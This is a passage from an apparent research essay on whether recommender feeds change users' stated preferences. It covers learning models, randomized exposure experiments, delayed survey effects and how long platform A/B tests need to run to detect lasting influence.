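An answer can also change with exposure even when the underlying preference stays fixed. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a person who doesn't know her own preferences and estimates them. After each experience, she compares how much she enjoyed it with how much she expected to, and uses the difference to revise her estimates.

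In this model, a viewer's later answers tend to be more accurate, but only if her experience is varied enough. Suppose a clip's value to her is the sum of what she gets from its celebrities and its music. She really gets 1 from celebrities and 3 from music, but believes the reverse. If her feed shows her only celebrity musicians, she expects each clip to be worth 4, and it is. Nothing surprises her, so she keeps saying in surveys that she wants celebrities. A single celebrity clip without music would begin to correct her belief, because she would expect 3 and get 1.

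Della Lena and colleagues prove that her estimates eventually become correct if and only if her experience keeps providing information about every combination of features. She learns fastest when she encounters each kind of content separately and equally often. A provider that knows her errors can stop her from learning by offering combinations in which those errors cancel out. A provider can also slow her learning without knowing her errors, by repeating the combinations she already sees most.

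Learning can also change her answers about content she hasn't just seen. In one of their examples, a person has tried four goods once each on their own, and also the first with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth. She then tries the first again and enjoys it one point more than she expected. Under their formula, her estimate of the first good rises by 0.38 and her estimate of the second falls by 0.15, because the first now deserves more of the credit for the time she had both, and the second less. Her estimate of the third rises by 0.06 and her estimate of the fourth falls by 0.03. A survey would record changes in all four answers, although none of her preferences had changed.

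The model assumes that preferences are fixed, so it can't show that they are. It also assumes that people remember all their experiences and weigh them as a statistician would.

Learning and a change in taste should have different effects when people see the same kinds of content in different proportions. Suppose a platform randomly assigns users to see either 80% celebrity clips and 20% cooking clips or the reverse. If people are learning fixed preferences, both groups see enough of each kind to find out what they like, so the difference between the groups' average answers should shrink over time. If taste moves towards whatever the feed shows, the difference should grow and then persist. In the exposure model, with cooking at 0 and celebrities at 1, average taste would settle near 0.8 in the group shown mostly celebrity clips and near 0.2 in the other.

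The clips would have to vary within each kind as well, with some celebrity clips containing music and others not. Otherwise, both groups could keep making the same mistake. The test would also have to last long enough for people to learn from the rarer kind.

### Judges who have been exposed too

A more general objection is that nobody can judge the feed independently. Suppose a user's quick rating of celebrity clips is suspect because she has watched so many. The platform can ask her to reflect, and then to reconsider, but she has still watched the same feed. A friend or a panel of experts will have had feeds of their own, and her answers from before she joined the platform reflect the television and magazines she grew up with. Each judge needs another to check them, which leads to an infinite regress, so it seems that no answer can serve as a standard for the feed.

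Carroll and colleagues face this problem in practice, because earlier recommenders have already influenced a platform's users. A forecast that starts from users' present preferences would miss any change that has already happened. They propose using people's behaviour to estimate what they preferred when they joined, then simulating how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. But people's preferences had already been influenced by other things before they joined. The random feed in the study isn't a neutral standard either, because it shows people more of whatever the platform has most of.

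The objection is right that no answer is free of all influence, but answers can still differ in how much they are affected. In the illustration, ten exposures move taste by 0.65 and judgment by at most 0.07, so a platform that wants to limit the feed's influence has a good reason to prefer judgment at that point. If judgment only lags behind taste, this advantage is mostly gone after 100 exposures, when taste has moved by 1.00 and judgment by 0.83. If something pulls judgment back, about half of the advantage is permanent.

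Researchers can also test whether an answer depends on exposure by comparing people with different amounts of it, without finding anyone who has had none. Suppose a platform randomly assigns some users a feed with 10% celebrity clips and others a feed with 50%. If both groups give the same considered answers about the clips after a year, those answers don't depend noticeably on that difference in exposure. If the answers differ, the size of the gap shows how strongly they depend on it.

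This comparison can't detect influences that all the groups share. Nearly all the students in Chen and Yang's experiment had grown up with a censored internet, so comparing them could show the effect of access to a foreign newspaper but not of their upbringing. Shared influences are a smaller problem for a platform choosing between two rankings, because they affect the answers under both, and the shaping problem arises when one ranking changes people's answers more than the other. Once the platform gives everyone the winning ranking, however, that ranking's influence is also shared, and the platform can no longer measure it unless it keeps some users on the old ranking.

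### Ways to check whether answers depend on exposure

A platform could ask new users what they want from a category before showing them any of it, which would give it a record that later exposure can't change. Those first answers may be poorly informed, as the Beijing students' low demand for foreign news was, so a later change doesn't by itself mean that the feed has distorted what users want. Being asked may also affect later answers. To measure that effect, the platform could ask a random half of users the first question and all of them the later one.

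Comparison groups show what would have happened without an intervention, but the feed can complicate the comparison. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that boosted clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. Randomly chosen users were shown these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. During the week of the campaign, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. They continued to use the platform more for several weeks after the boost ended.

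Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which they say had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted until their response to the reminders led it to show them more. The changes the researchers found in the feed's recommendations fit this explanation. But the reminders could also have increased some people's taste for celebrities, and it is hard to tell from viewing records alone whether the campaign revealed a taste or created it.

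In either case, a temporary difference in exposure became a lasting one. If the platform had surveyed both groups a month later, it might have concluded that one week of clips had changed people's answers for a month, when their feeds had differed the whole time. A test of lasting influence should therefore fix the proportions of content during the exposure period, then give both groups the same feed before the final survey.

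Answers to delayed questions may be harder to interpret than they seem. If the groups' answers move back together once everyone has the same feed, the influence was temporary. But with a considered judgment, the difference could also grow after the exposure ends. Suppose the user in the illustration stops seeing celebrity clips after ten days. If her taste stays at 0.65 and her judgment continues to close 2% of the gap between them each day, her judgment would rise from 0.07 to 0.44 over the next 50 days, so a survey on the tenth day would have missed most of the influence.

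If her taste faded during the break, as the habituation variant predicts, her judgment would rise less or fall back. Asking only once after the break could therefore mislead in either direction. A better plan is to ask several times, with a different random sample of users each time so that nobody repeats an earlier answer.

Each survey should collect quick ratings and considered judgments of the same clips, again from separate people, because giving one could influence the other. If the feed doesn't affect considered judgments, the groups will differ only in their quick ratings. If it affects considered judgments less than quick ratings, or affects them later, the groups will at first differ in both. Only later surveys can show which is happening, because the difference in considered judgments will level off if the effect is weaker, but keep growing towards the difference in quick ratings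 if it is delayed.

### How long a test has to run

The best evidence on timing comes from the platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 participants from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments at the platforms typically last between three days and three months.

The participants didn't think short tests usually pick the wrong version. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the size of an effect often changes over time. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size (its half-life). In an experiment on the number of advertisements at the music service Pandora, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months, which implies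 a half-life of at least about two months.

If effects approach their final size at a steady rate, as Google found in experiments with ads, these half-lives show how much of the effect a test of a given length would measure.

| Length of test | Share of final effect, half-life of one month | Share of final effect, half-life of two months |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 15% | 8% |
| Two weeks | 28% | 15% |
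| Three months | 88% | 65% |
| Six months | 98% | 88% |

Small early effects are also hard to detect. A test would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect a final effect of *d* = 0.05. If only 15% of that effect has appeared after a week, a test at that point would need about 280,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting it, and all of them would have to answer the survey.

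The half-lives describe how often people use a service and how they respond to advertisements, so survey answers may change at a different pace. Considered answers could well change more slowly, because judgment changes only after taste does. In the delay version of the illustration, judgment takes about 45 days to move halfway, which is between the two half-lives. After a week, though, it has moved only 3% of the way, less than either column of the table would suggest.

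A test has to run longer still to distinguish delay from partial resistance, because it must show whether the answers have stopped changing. In the illustration, judgment reaches 0.80 after 90 days if it is merely delayed and 0.48 if something pulls it back. A platform that measured 0.48 on day 90 couldn't tell whether the cause was resistance or a slower delay. By day 180, the two figures would be 0.97 and 0.50, and the second would hardly have changed. On this evidence, three months is a reasonable minimum for detecting that considered answers depend on exposure, but showing that they resist it takes at least six months, with several surveys along the way.

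Some effects shrink over time. When Pinterest tested badges, the increase in daily use fell from 7% to 2.5% over more than a year. Effects can also change direction. The workshop's participants considered this rare, but one exception they named was changes to signals of content quality or relevance, which survey-based rankings often rely on. When Facebook began sending only the most relevant notifications, people spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they were spending more time than the comparison group.

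Long tests have their own problems. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms often keep adding features during a long experiment, so the final difference reflects a series of changes. The algorithm also keeps learning from new data, even if nobody edits it. To study exposure, a platform would have to freeze the proportions of content for months, leaving some users with a feed it could already improve.

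Average ratings can also rise because dissatisfied users leave before the test ends. The platform would need to survey people who have left too, for example by email.
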